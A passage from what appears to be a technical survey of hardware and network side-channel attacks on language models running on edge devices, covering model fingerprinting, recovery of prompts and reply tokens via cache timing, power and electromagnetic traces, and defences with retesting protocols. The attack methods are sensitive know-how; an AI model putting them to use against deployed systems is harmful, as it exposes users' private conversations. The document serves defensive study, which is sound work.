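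A classifier that chose among the 50 words was right 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. It was still useful when trained on far fewer recordings, with 66.1% accuracy from 100 per word and 89.0% from 250. When the model produced a medical word that was not on the list, the classifier often labelled it confidently as one of the 50. An attacker would then get the word wrong but could still guess that the conversation was about health.

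To recover words outside the list, the researchers trained a network to estimate the 2,048 numbers that enter the final scoring step. They then used Llama's public weights to turn those numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 training words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 new words, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67.0% of recordings, but almost never in the top five. An attacker may therefore be able to infer the topic of a reply, but not read the reply itself.

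The same 2,048 numbers also carry information about the prompt. The researchers trained another model to reconstruct prompts from these numbers, using about 2.55 million examples that they generated with a downloaded copy of Llama. In a test on 1,024 prompts, the reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match, and 88.7% contained the right keyword. However, every test prompt was the same sentence with a different keyword, and the keyword was the word the language model was about to produce. The result doesn't show that someone could recover a patient's long description of their symptoms.

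These attacks depend heavily on knowing the model. The attacker must first record the same model running on the same type of board, and also needs the weights to recover new words or prompts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and Alhalawani and colleagues did not test whether an attack prepared on the original model would still work on a fine-tuned version. Someone who bought the same product could train the 50-word classifier on it without learning the model's name, if they could make the product produce those words.

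The attacks would also be harder outside the laboratory. They used a fixed clock speed and a trigger signal, and Alhalawani and colleagues list differences between recording sessions as another obstacle. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a pilot test on the same type of board, in which emissions revealed the number of output tokens and some tokens produced distinguishable traces.

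Attacks through the processor's cache have recovered much longer texts. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) targeted the table that converts tokens to numbers, which has one row per token. Their spy program, running with ordinary user rights, opened the model file, which let it share the table in memory with the language model's program. It then timed reloads from the cache, the technique that Weiss and colleagues later used to detect new tokens. The timings showed which row the other program had just read, and therefore which token.

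Output tokens appeared one at a time, in order, but prompt tokens appeared almost together, so Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to put the prompt tokens back in order. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters on a desktop computer. On average, the recovered replies were 94.8% similar to the originals and the recovered prompts were 82.7% similar, measured by the number of characters that would need changing. For prompts of about 200 tokens, similarity fell to between 32% and 34%, although the meaning was usually still close to the original.

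This attack gains little from hardware fingerprinting, because a program that can open the model file can normally read the model's name in it. The exception is when the two programs can't share the file directly. For that case, Gao and colleagues suggest using a feature of some operating systems that merges identical pages of memory. An attacker who couldn't read the owner's file would then need an identical copy, and so would have to know the model's exact version and quantisation.

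Weiss and colleagues state that their attack requires no knowledge of the model's family, version or quantisation. The spy program detects when the program running the model is about to convert a token to text, then measures which of 64 parts of a small cache the conversion uses. Thousands of tokens share each part, so a single measurement identified the right token less than 1% of the time. A language model trained on sequences of these measurements used context to fill in the text.

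In controlled tests, the attack succeeded on 57% to 87% of full replies in general conversations and 60% to 93% in medical ones. Another language model rated whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original, and its ratings were sometimes too lenient. For example, it counted a sentence about cyanobacteria and fungi as a success when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. On a working installation of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, the attack succeeded on 30% of opening segments, compared with 62% in the equivalent controlled test.

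The attacker needs to be able to send the model prompts, but does not need to know which model it is. Weiss and colleagues used 250 chosen prompts, which took about six minutes, to train an attack that succeeded just over 55% of the time on opening segments. The training applies only to that running copy of the program, so the attacker has to repeat it after a restart. The method also needs a processor core that runs two threads at once, which many Intel laptops have but the Raspberry Pi 5 does not.

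The model's architecture matters more in *MoEcho* (2025), which infers private text from the blocks that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. The attack worked on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, but an ordinary Llama model uses the same blocks for every token, so there is no choice to observe. An attacker who identified the model's family would therefore know whether this method was worth trying.

### Whether a public model's name is worth hiding

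There is an obvious objection to treating identification as a harm. Many models for edge devices are free downloads, and companies often advertise which one they use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 even requires products built on it to display the words "Built with Llama". An attacker could also skip identification and try the most popular models in turn. With k equally likely candidates and an attack that works only on the right one, the average number of attempts is:

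(k + 1) ÷ 2

For ten candidates, that is 5.5 attempts. If failed attempts are quick and nobody notices them, identification saves very little.

The objection is convincing for a hobbyist's Raspberry Pi or a product that already names its model. It is weaker when a company wants to keep its choice of model secret. The company might present an assistant as its own technology while running a competitor's model, or it might have promised a customer to avoid certain suppliers. It could lose a contract if its choice were exposed, even though anyone can download the model. But the customer may have a right to know, so exposure isn't always a harm to prevent. Wimbauer and colleagues similarly point out that a customer who can identify the GPU behind a service can check whether the provider is supplying what it promised.

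Some weaknesses are also specific to particular versions of a model. Pasquini and colleagues give the example of glitch tokens, which appear rarely in a model's training data and can trigger strange output. If someone publishes a weakness after a product has shipped, an offline device may keep the affected version for years. The device's owner then has a reason to hide the version, though updating the model would be better.

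Identification is most valuable when the next attack needs a lot of preparation. Collecting 250 recordings for each of 50 words takes 12,500 recordings for one model, or 125,000 for ten candidate models. An attacker who already knows the model avoids nine-tenths of that work. Knowing the model's name is more useful for this preparation when its weights are public. Alhalawani and colleagues could not have generated their 2.55 million training prompts in software without being able to download Llama.

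### Cheaper ways to learn the name

An attacker who wants a model's name will usually try something easier than a hardware trace. The easiest method is to ask the model, but this is unreliable. Of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested, only one gave its exact version correctly, and several answered that they were ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. An owner can also instruct a model to give a false name.

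Comparing a model's answers with those of known models works much better. LLMmap distinguished 42 versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. Blocking those questions would not be enough, because a larger number of ordinary-looking questions still gave 90% accuracy. An attacker who can only read the output could use the method in *FDLLM* (2025), which identifies models from their text alone, with a reported average accuracy of 95% on newly released models.

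An attacker who can reach the device's storage may not need to analyse hardware traces. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) explains that an attacker can reverse engineer a model on a user's device to obtain its structure and weights. A Raspberry Pi often keeps its files on a removable memory card, and an attacker can copy the model file in minutes unless the owner has encrypted it. This is worse for the owner than having the model identified, because the copy includes any private fine-tuning. Encrypting the file should therefore usually come before hiding the hardware trace.

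A hardware trace becomes the easiest way to identify a model when the owner has blocked the other ways. Suppose a sealed box in a factory uses a language model to read sensor logs, keeps the model file encrypted, and shows only "normal" or "call an engineer". An attacker can't send it prompts, and two fixed messages are too little text to identify a model. The box's power draw or emissions might still reveal which model it runs.

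## Restricting access to hardware readings

The simplest way to protect a hardware trace is to stop other software from recording it. An owner can let only administrators access the readings, make the readings coarser, or move the model to memory or a device that other programs can't observe. These measures work mainly against programs with ordinary user rights. Someone with a probe or an antenna can still record a trace without using the device's software.

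### Hiding or blurring the readings

The owner has to restrict every useful reading, because an observer can use any that remain available. In Patwari and colleagues' test on the Jetson Nano, hiding memory use and GPU load would have lowered the observer's accuracy on known models by only about ten percentage points, because processor load alone was still enough to identify most of them. On a Raspberry Pi, Malan and colleagues needed only the clock speed.

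Chaudhuri and colleagues propose that GPU makers let only administrators read power and temperature, while ordinary users still see utilisation and memory use. This restriction would block their attack, Energon, but an observer on a Jetson could still get the readings that Patwari and colleagues used.

After receiving a report of Energon, NVIDIA replied that telemetry should be disabled for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing (which runs work inside protected hardware) and GPUs partitioned between users. It added that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. The advice to disable telemetry is sensible, but it relies on whoever runs the machine to do so.

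Some programs need readings to avoid overheating or to show battery use, so an owner may prefer to make them less precise. NVIDIA's *Power Measurement Tool*, a guide for its automotive boards, describes how the INA3221 power sensor does this. Jetson boards use the same sensor. It can average over N samples, where N is between 1 and 1,024:

new reading = old reading + (new sample − old reading) ÷ N

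Suppose the sensor takes a sample every 2 milliseconds and N is 1,024. A burst of power lasting one 14-millisecond token moves the reading by only 0.7% of the burst's height, so the observer can't make out individual tokens. A 3.7-second reply moves the reading by 84% of the full increase in power, so the observer can still see that the model is running and roughly how much power it draws. The observer could reverse the formula to recover the samples, but that would multiply any rounding error by about 1,000.

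Reporting hardware readings less often has a similar effect. At one reading per second, an observer can't distinguish individual layers or tokens, but can still see how much memory the model occupies, such as 1.7 GB.

### What Jetson, Android and desktop GPUs restrict

On Jetson boards, power readings are now harder to get than memory readings. *CVE-2021-1071* (2021), listed by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw that could let unauthorised users read a Jetson's power use. The flaw affected the Nano, TX2, Xavier NX and several other boards running software older than version r32.5, and has a medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10.

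In the NVIDIA developer forum post *Permissions on sysfs ina3221 files for JP451*, Matt reported that any user could read the power-sensor files on a TX2 with older software, but only an administrator could read them on a Xavier NX with JetPack 4.5.1. His company's product displayed those readings, and he didn't want to run the whole application as an administrator, so he considered dropping the feature or writing a small service to fetch the readings.

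Such a service can reopen the leak. In another thread, *Run tegrastats only once and not loop*, a developer found that some readings from NVIDIA's monitoring tool required administrator rights, so he wrote a service that ran as an administrator and passed the readings to ordinary programs. A safer service would give each program only what it needs, such as a warning that the chip is too hot.

The restriction seems to apply to newer boards too. LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, warns users of its Jetson AGX Orin that power monitoring in NVIDIA's graphical tool may not work without administrator rights. Alumet's Jetson plugin, which measures energy use on Jetson software versions 32 to 36, also needs permission to read the sensor files.

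NVIDIA's *Tegrastats Utility* guide says the tool reports memory use, processor load, GPU load and temperatures, and its instructions for running the tool don't call for administrator rights. Bonghi's *Jetson Stats*, another monitoring tool, is advertised as showing processor, GPU and memory use without those rights. Deleting the tools would do little, because a user can copy them back or read the same system files directly. The owner has to restrict the files themselves, which may stop some ordinary programs from working.

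Android adds random noise to its power readings, a change made in Plotnikov's *Add random noise to power monitor readings*. A later version of the code, published by e Foundation, which maintains a variant of Android, gives fine-grained readings only to apps with a special permission. Random noise is a weak defence if it changes with every request, because averaging 100 readings makes it ten times smaller. Reusing the same noise for a while prevents apps from averaging it out.

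Phones also have sensors that can reveal power use indirectly. *Power-Related Side-Channel Attacks using the Android Sensor Framework* (2025) examined the sensors that apps can read without special permission and found that many of their signals depend on power use. In extreme cases, a heavy processor load turned the needle of a compass app by about 30 degrees. It is unknown whether these signals are precise enough to identify a language model, but restricting the official power readings doesn't stop apps from detecting power use in other ways.

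Access to readings on NVIDIA's desktop and server GPUs is roughly the reverse of that on the Jetson. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, newer cards often disable the detailed performance counters that earlier attacks used, or limit them to administrators. Any user can still read power and temperature.

### Attacks that need only a clock

Nazari and colleagues argue that access limits cannot stop their throttling attack, because it relies only on how long the attacker's own program takes to run. Any program can read a clock, and they report that a precision of about 100 microseconds is enough for the attack. Making clocks coarser than that would disrupt many ordinary programs.

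The objection is correct in principle, but the attack works only while the chip is slowing down to stay within a limit. An administrator can cause this slowdown by lowering the limit. An ordinary program has to push the chip over the limit by loading at least two-thirds of the idle processor cores, and even then the attack was less accurate in these tests.

An owner can make this attack harder by restricting how many cores an untrusted program may use. If a model runs on four cores of an eight-core chip, the attacker needs at least three of the other four, so a program confined to one core probably couldn't trigger the slowdown by itself. On a four-core Raspberry Pi, the model often uses every core, so there may be no idle ones. The attacker's program would then compete with the model for the same cores, and the owner might notice slower replies.

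The attack on language models has not been tested on phones or small boards, but Taneja and colleagues showed that ordinary code can exploit throttling on a phone. Their web page ran a demanding graphics filter on a Google Pixel 6 Pro and timed it to infer whether a hidden pixel was black or white. The inference was correct 81.8% of the time and took 9.6 seconds per pixel. At that speed, a language model might finish a short reply before the attacker learned much about it.

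They recommend better cooling, or running the chip well below its power and heat limits. When they held the clock speed constant on two GPUs, the timing difference between black and white pixels disappeared. How much speed the owner gives up depends on how much margin they need. In the earlier example, two workloads would draw 12 and 13 watts at full speed on a chip limited to 10. Fixing the clock at 91% of full speed would keep both below the limit, at about 9.0 and 9.8 watts. The owner would need an even lower speed to allow for a program that deliberately adds load.

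A fixed clock would also defeat Malan and colleagues' attack, which depends on changes in clock speed, but it wouldn't hide differences in power draw. It may even help someone with a magnetic probe. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the Raspberry Pi's clock to make their recordings more consistent.

### Separate memory and separate devices

Nazari and colleagues also state that a straightforward memory isolation technique would defeat the attack by Patwari and colleagues, but they don't specify the technique or test it. Ordinary isolation, which operating systems already provide, wouldn't be enough. It stops one program from reading another's memory, but the attack needs only the total amount of memory in use across the device.

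The owner could hide that total by running untrusted software in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own fixed share of memory. A program inside it would normally see only that share. On an 8 GB board, giving the virtual machine 2 GB leaves 6 GB for the model and everything else. The owner must also block the virtual machine's access to the board's power and temperature sensors, because dividing the memory does not hide their readings. Energon, for example, used card-wide sensors. Shared components can also leak information. In *PAGE404*, a program in one GPU partition identified models in another by timing a shared driver.

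Running the model on a separate board with no other applications avoids most of these problems, because an app on the owner's phone can't read the board's memory use or slow its processor. But the owner has to pay for a second device and keep it secure, and a network observer can measure the traffic when the phone and the board exchange prompts and replies.

### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

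Virtual machines and file permissions do not protect the model from the device's administrator. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to provide that protection by using hardware to block the main operating system from reading a protected area of memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) reports that one version, ARM's TrustZone, remains widely used on edge and mobile devices. NVIDIA's H100 extends similar protection to GPU memory, but it is a server chip.

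Language models are hard to run in TrustZone because they need so much memory. Permanently reserving several gigabytes would leave too little for other apps on many phones. Releasing the memory after each reply means reloading the model for the next one. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting delay on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a single-board computer with 16 GB of memory. For an 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, reloading added 11.6 seconds before the model could start processing the prompt.

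TrustZone can protect only continuous blocks of memory, so the operating system first had to move other programs' data out of the way, which took up to 4.2 seconds. Reading the weights from storage took 4.1 seconds, and decrypting them took 0.9 seconds. Starting the software took most of the remaining time. A basic TrustZone set-up had no access to the board's NPU, so the main processor had to process the prompt, which took another 164 seconds for 512 tokens.

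TZ-LLM reduces the delay by loading and decrypting later layers while it computes earlier ones, which is possible because a model always uses its layers in the same order. It also keeps some of the first layers in protected memory between requests if there is room, and saves a copy of the software's starting state. TrustZone and the main operating system take turns using the NPU. The main operating system schedules the work, and a small driver inside TrustZone runs the protected jobs.

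Across four models and three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM cut the average wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with the basic TrustZone version. For an owner, the more useful comparison is with an unprotected program that also loads its weights for each request. TZ-LLM's wait was 5% to 28% longer than that program's, and its decoding was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, the wait was several times as long for short chat prompts and 8% to 21% longer for the two sets of longer prompts.

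### What protected memory still reveals

These results show that a small board can keep a model's weights secret with tolerable overhead. However, TZ-LLM's design makes it harder to hide which model the board runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the main operating system can see the size of each block of weights when the protected area requests memory, and how long each protected NPU job takes. They note that this information may reveal the model's structure, though not the values of its weights.

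An administrator could learn more from those sizes than from the device's total memory use. The museum kiosk's two candidates, Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, are almost the same size overall, but the matrix that produces the keys is twice as large in SmolLM3. At 8.5 bits per weight, including scaling factors, that matrix takes 1.11 MB in SmolLM3 and 0.56 MB in Qwen. An administrator who can see each matrix's size could tell the two models apart from a single memory request.

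Permanently reserving one large block would hide these sizes, but it would waste memory again. The encrypted file's length can also identify the model, because encryption normally leaves it almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues suggest loading dummy data and running dummy computations, which are disguises of the kind covered in the next section.

Memory protection controls who can read the weights, but it doesn't remove other hardware traces. The device still has to fetch the weights and do the same arithmetic, so the ceiling on decoding speed stays the same, and each pass through the layers still draws power and produces emissions. Forough and colleagues treat resistance to side channels as a separate goal from keeping a model confidential, and list leakage during token generation as an open problem.

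The person with a probe is therefore largely unaffected. TrustZone also does not encrypt memory, so someone with physical access might still recover the weights from the memory chips.

The table shows how each measure affects the five observers, assuming that an administrator can change the device's ordinary settings but cannot break into the protected area.

| Measure | Ordinary program | Administrator | Network observer | Nearby antenna | Physical access |
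|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit power, temperature and clock readings to administrators | Blocks direct readings, but not throttling attacks | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Limit memory and load readings to administrators | Blocks direct readings, but not shared-hardware timing | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Report readings less often or less precisely | Hides short events, but not memory size or average power | Can undo it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
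| Limit cores and fix a low clock speed | Makes throttling attacks harder | Can undo it | Little effect | May help the observer | May help the observer |
| Put untrusted software in a virtual machine | Hides total memory use, and sensors if the owner blocks them | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Run the model on a separate device | Blocks programs on the user's main device | Blocks the main device's administrator | Creates traffic to observe | No effect | No effect |
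| Run the model in a TEE | Hides weights, but not total memory use or timing | Hides weights, but may reveal the model's structure | No effect | No effect | Leaves power and emissions measurable |

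## Disguising the signal itself and retesting the device

Access limits don't stop someone with a probe, and an owner can't always block software from every reading. The owner can instead make the measurements less useful. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this but tested few of them. There appears to be no published test of whether disguising an edge device's memory use, power draw or emissions prevents someone from identifying its language model, so the benefits and drawbacks below are based partly on calculation.

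### Reserving a fixed amount of memory

A runtime can claim the same amount of memory whichever model it loads, so that total memory use reflects the size of that block. It has to claim the whole block before it loads the weights, and write to all of it, because Linux normally counts memory as used only after a program has written to it.

Allocating the same size memory block for every candidate model hides the most about which one is running, but also wastes the most memory. Llama 3.2 1B at 4.5 bits per weight, with a cache for 4,096 tokens, needs about 0.83 GB. It would have to occupy about 2.1 GB to look like a 3-billion-parameter model.

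Using several block sizes wastes less memory. Suppose an observer has 16 equally likely candidates, the owner's software spreads them evenly over four block sizes, and total memory is the only reading available. Then:

information needed to name the model = log₂ 16 = 4 bits

information that the block size reveals = log₂ 4 = 2 bits

The observer still lacks two of the four bits. Four candidates remain, so a guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 6% without any reading.

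Protection depends on how the models are spread across the blocks. If three of the four blocks held one model each and the fourth held the other 13, the block size would reveal only about one bit on average, but anyone running one of those three models would have no protection. An owner should therefore check how many other models share their block, rather than rely on the average.

Badly chosen block sizes can even help the observer. The museum kiosk's two candidates, Qwen2.5 3B and SmolLM3 3B, need about 1.89 and 2.03 GB with a cache for 4,096 tokens. If blocks came in 2 and 4 GB sizes, Qwen2.5 would take 2 GB and SmolLM3 would take 4 GB, making a small difference obvious. A 2.5 GB block would fit either model.

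Real readings rarely separate the candidates this neatly, but researchers can still estimate how many bits the readings reveal. Pouryousef and colleagues made this estimate for the encrypted traffic of ten models. Identifying one model out of ten takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The sizes of packet bursts revealed about 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets revealed 1.68. A defence that hid only the gaps would therefore leave an observer with nearly all the information needed to identify the model.

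### Running dummy work

Dummy work is computation whose results the device throws away. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy models on the GPU alongside the real one to mask its emissions from ModelSpy. They did not test this against ModelSpy, but they cite an earlier study in which it worked against another electromagnetic attack. They warn that it could slow the real model considerably.

The slowdown from dummy work is easy to estimate when memory bandwidth is the limit. If dummy work takes half the bandwidth of a 102 GB/s Jetson, the maximum speed of Llama 3.2 1B falls from 147 tokens per second to about 73.

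Xie, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Wireless Security*, designed dummy work specifically for language models on edge servers. Their generator multiplies random matrices with the same dimensions as the model's layers, which should exercise the same circuits as real inference. In a plot of processor load, the peaks from individual requests disappear into a steady high load. The paper calls the real requests statistically indistinguishable from the background but reports no classifier or statistical test. Processor load is also a much coarser measurement than emissions.

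Their design also has a different purpose, which is to hide when the server is answering someone. The dummy tasks may even help an observer identify the model, because each one repeats the dimensions of the real model's layers.

To hide the model's identity, the dummy work would have to imitate other candidates. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and Qwen2.5 1.5B has 28, so the runtime could repeat 12 of Llama's layers in each pass and discard the results. This would need hardly any extra memory but, at 0.34 milliseconds per layer, would lengthen a pass by 60%, from 6.8 to 10.9 milliseconds. A fast probe could still distinguish the two models, because each of Llama's layers takes longer than one of Qwen's.

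Ordinary background work seems to do little to hide a model. It made almost no difference to Energon, the attack by Chaudhuri and colleagues. The much larger drop in accuracy on the Jetson Nano occurred with a classifier that had not been trained with the second program running.

The other drawback is energy use. A phone chip that draws 5.4 watts while decoding uses about 11 watt-hours a day if it decodes for two hours. Keeping it at that level all day with dummy work would use about 130 watt-hours, several times what a phone battery holds. A kiosk plugged into the wall could run this way if its case can shed the heat.

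### Altering the computation

Sanjaya and colleagues sort defences against power measurement by what they change. Masking changes the algorithm, dual-rail encoding changes the chip's logic, and noise injection changes its circuits. Dual-rail encoding carries each bit on a pair of wires so that the amount of switching stays nearly constant. The owner of a finished phone or Jetson can't change the chip's logic or circuits, so they can only change the software.

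In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) recovered the weights of small neural networks on three microcontrollers by timing single operations. A multiplication, for instance, took longer with some numbers than with others. They then rewrote the arithmetic so that each operation took the same time regardless of the numbers.

The effect on speed depended on the chip. With the new arithmetic, 25 multiplications and additions took 8,541 clock cycles instead of 6,828 on the ATmega328P, an increase of 25%. They took 2,258 instead of 8,406 on the ARM Cortex-M0+, and 209 instead of 7,530 on a RISC-V chip. These two chips ran faster because the new arithmetic replaced slow floating-point routines with integer operations that their hardware could do directly. It also cut storage for the weights by a quarter.

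The defence closed the timing leak but left a power leak, which a retest of timing alone would have missed. On the ATmega328P, about 25 power measurements were enough to tell whether the input to one of the rewritten operations was positive or negative. Maji and colleagues could also still recover a weight's sign and size from the power used in multiplication.

Alhalawani and colleagues propose two changes of this kind for language models, and leave both untested. The first is to shuffle the order of the many small multiplications inside a step, so that recordings of the same step no longer line up. The second is masking. If h is the list of numbers entering the final scoring step and W is the vocabulary table, the program can draw a random list r and compute:

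W × h = W × (h − r) + W × r

Neither part on the right depends on h alone, so a probe gets less useful information. If the program has to calculate both parts for every token, the step takes about twice as long, which would be about 45 milliseconds instead of 22.5 on their Raspberry Pi.

Both proposals are meant to protect the words in a reply. They would do little to hide the model's identity, because the number of layers stays the same and each layer needs the previous one's output, so the layers can't be reordered.

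### Switching between variants

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose hiding a model's architecture by having the device pick one of several versions of the model at random for each request. The owner would prepare these versions by pruning, which removes parts of a model, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The researchers did not test this proposal or the sensor restriction covered earlier.

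Random choice protects a single reply better than a week of replies. With four equally likely versions, the chance that an observer has not yet seen a particular one after n replies is:

(1 − 1/4)ⁿ

If a device picks one of four versions at random for each reply, the chance that a given version has not appeared after ten replies is 5.6%, so an observer will soon have traces of all four. If only one product uses those four versions together, the observer can identify the product from them.

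An attacker who buys the same product could also record every version and give them all the same label. Switching between versions then makes classification somewhat harder, but the traces can still identify the model. Switching would work better if several companies used overlapping sets of models, which is difficult to arrange.

The owner has to store all the versions and either keep them all in memory or load one for each request. Loading Llama 3.2 1B took 2 seconds on the GPU of a Jetson Orin NX, which users would notice. The versions may also differ in quality, so the owner must check each one before release.

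### Releasing tokens at a fixed rate

A device that streams its replies can hold finished tokens briefly and send them one at a time at fixed intervals. The packets must all be the same size, and the device should send an encrypted filler packet whenever no token is ready.

The clock must be slow enough for the slowest candidate model. On the Xiaomi 15 phone, Llama 3.2 1B takes about 14 milliseconds per token and Qwen2.5 1.5B about 19. At one token every 25 milliseconds, a 256-token reply takes 6.4 seconds with either model, compared with 3.7 seconds for Llama and 4.7 for Qwen at full speed. The total length of the stream still reveals roughly how long the reply was, unless the device rounds it up with more filler.

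*Whisper Leak* describes fixed-rate sending with padding as strong protection that adds considerable traffic and delay. The extra traffic is a serious expense for a cloud provider with millions of users. On a home network, 40 small packets a second is trivial, so the main drawback is the delay.

The paper instead tested three measures with less overhead. The attacker wanted to know whether a conversation with a cloud model was about money laundering. The score below is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

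| Measure | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in batches of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. Batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models in that comparison. Injecting fake packets increased traffic two- to threefold, and its effect on attacks varied widely. It lowered the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when the attacker used only packet sizes, but lowered the score for Gemini 1.5 Flash by only half a point when the attacker used only timing.

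*Mirage* (2026) tested a stronger form of timing protection on Qwen1.5-1.8B. Some servers keep results from processing earlier prompts, so an unusually quick answer can reveal that someone has already sent the same text. Mirage delays quick answers until they resemble slow ones. On a server handling up to 16 requests at once, an attacker's score for telling quick answers from slow ones stayed between 0.53 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

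Delaying every quick answer raised their average latency to 476 milliseconds. The default setting, which leaves some of them undelayed, kept it at 44 milliseconds, and one of the attacks did no better than guessing under either setting. The secret is a stored prompt, so the result doesn't apply directly to model identity, but it suggests that an owner should look for the few moments that leak most before slowing everything down.

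Fixed-rate output gives no protection against a probe or another program on the device.

### Adding electrical noise

A device can add noise to its power trace by switching a small extra load on and off at random. As with Android's noisy power readings, an observer can remove some of this noise by averaging n independent readings, which reduces it by a factor of √n.

Suppose the average power draw of two models differs by 0.1 watts and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 watt. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B differ by about this much on the main processor of a OnePlus 15. Averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to 0.1 watts, the same as the difference. This takes about 14 seconds at the 7 readings per second that Energon used.

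That gives the observer an advantage, but not a reliable answer. With roughly bell-shaped noise and two equally likely models, the observer would be right about 69% of the time. The observer would need about 1,080 readings, or two and a half minutes, to be right 95% of the time. With traces of 120 seconds, the length Energon used, the observer would be right about 93% of the time.

These figures assume that the device generates text throughout, that the observer already knows each model's average power under the same settings, and that the noise averages out to a known level. They also assume that the noise in each reading is independent. If the extra load changes only once a second, seven readings share nearly the same noise, and 100 independent values take 100 seconds to collect. If it changes only once per reply, the observer needs about 100 replies. Slower changes therefore make the noise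 harder to average out, but they also make the shape of each reply easier to see.

A load can only add power, so one that switches evenly between 0 and 2 watts to get the required spread adds 1 watt on average, nearly a fifth of what the phone's chip draws while decoding. It still wouldn't hide when a reply starts and stops, because the power changes by several watts at those moments. An observer who knew the number of tokens could use the reply's duration instead of the power level.

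### Radio noise and shielding

Jamming is the other countermeasure Xiao and colleagues propose against ModelSpy. They did not build a jammer, but their test with a busy Wi-Fi router gives some idea of the effect. The router lowered layer accuracy by about nine percentage points from 1 metre away and by only half a point from 2 metres.

A purpose-built jammer could be stronger, but it would have to cover a wide band because the emissions spread across at least 5 to 6 GHz. It would also disrupt the owner's Wi-Fi, and many countries ban deliberate jamming.

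Shielding weakens the emissions before they leave the device. Alhalawani et al. and Xie et al. recommend it but did not measure its effect. The ModelSpy tests showed that ordinary walls are no substitute.

A metal case that cut field strength to a tenth (20 decibels) would reduce a 6-metre range to roughly 60 centimetres, if the field weakens in proportion to distance and the observer uses the same equipment. A better antenna would recover some of that range. Gaps for vents and cables let emissions out. The power cable also carries a usable signal, so the case needs filters where cables enter. The case must also let heat escape, and a device that uses Wi-Fi needs its antenna outside.

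Shielding does not stop someone who can open the case and put a probe inside, and it has no effect on readings that software collects. It is probably most useful for a sealed, stationary device in a public place, where the likely observer is a passer-by.

### The tests closest to language models on edge devices

The table lists each disguise with the closest available evidence. None of these tests measured whether an attacker who retrained on defended traces could still identify a language model on an edge device.

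| Disguise | Main cost | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory block | Unused memory | No test apparent |
| Dummy work | Energy, heat and speed | Xie and colleagues plotted processor load, without trying a classifier |
| Same-time arithmetic | From 25% slower to much faster | Maji and colleagues, on small networks; power still leaked |
| Shuffling and masking | Up to twice the time for a masked step | Proposal only |
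| Switching variants | Storage, loading time and extra quality checks | Proposal only |
| Fixed-rate output | Slower replies | *Mirage* tested a related method, with stored prompts as the secret |
| Electrical noise | Extra power | Calculation only |
| Jamming | Disrupted Wi-Fi | Xiao and colleagues, with a router standing in for a jammer |
| Shielding | Heat and bulk | Proposal only |

The best evidence on model identity comes from network traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues treated rewording the prompts and varying the temperature setting as lightweight countermeasures. The drops in accuracy described earlier come from a classifier trained on traffic without the countermeasures, so they probably overstate the protection against an attacker who prepares for them.

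### Retesting with the defence on

A disguise changes the traces, so earlier test results no longer apply. The assessor should repeat the protocol given earlier, using new recordings of every candidate made while the defence is running. The test should assume an adaptive attacker who knows which defence the device uses and retrains on defended traces, because anyone who can buy the product can do this. The assessor should withhold from the attacker only the random numbers that the device generates while it runs.

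ModelSpy's results show that testing a disguise without retraining the classifier can be misleading. Switching from PyTorch to TensorFlow would have looked like a fairly successful disguise against a classifier trained only on PyTorch, but training on both frameworks removed nearly all of that protection.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested deliberate disguises on a different problem: detecting whether a server GPU was training a model when its operator tried to make the training look like inference. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A detector trained without any disguised examples caught the most difficult disguise only 30% to 74% of the time. Training the detector on the other three disguises raised this to 48–88%, and adding a rule for a brief dip in power that the disguise failed to hide raised it to 98–100%.

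At least three classifiers are worth training:

| Classifier | Training traces | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | Recorded without the defence | Shows how much a weak test would flatter the defence |
| Adaptive, one channel | Recorded with the defence, using one kind of reading | Finds the reading that still gives the model away |
| Adaptive, all channels | Recorded with the defence, using every reading that the observer could collect | Decides whether the device passes |

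The combined classifier matters because clues that are insufficient alone can identify a model together. In the example with 16 models, the block size left four candidates. Timing supplies the remaining two bits if those four generate tokens at clearly different speeds, but adds little if their speeds are nearly the same. The assessor can only find out by recording block size and timing simultaneously, with synchronised clocks.

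The retest should also vary the recording time. Noise and random switching both protect less as the observer collects more data, so a device that passes on one reply might fail on a hundred. The assessor should decide in advance how long a real observer could keep recording, and test at that length.

The same sessions should also measure the defence's overhead by recording energy use over a typical day, the wait for the first token, the time to finish a reply and peak memory use, each with and without the defence. Energy should be measured over a whole day because dummy work uses most of its energy when the device would otherwise be idle. A meter on the power supply is better than the device's own sensors, whose readings the owner may have blurred. The test should also run long enough for the device to heat up, since extra heat from the defence can cause throttling and slow replies.

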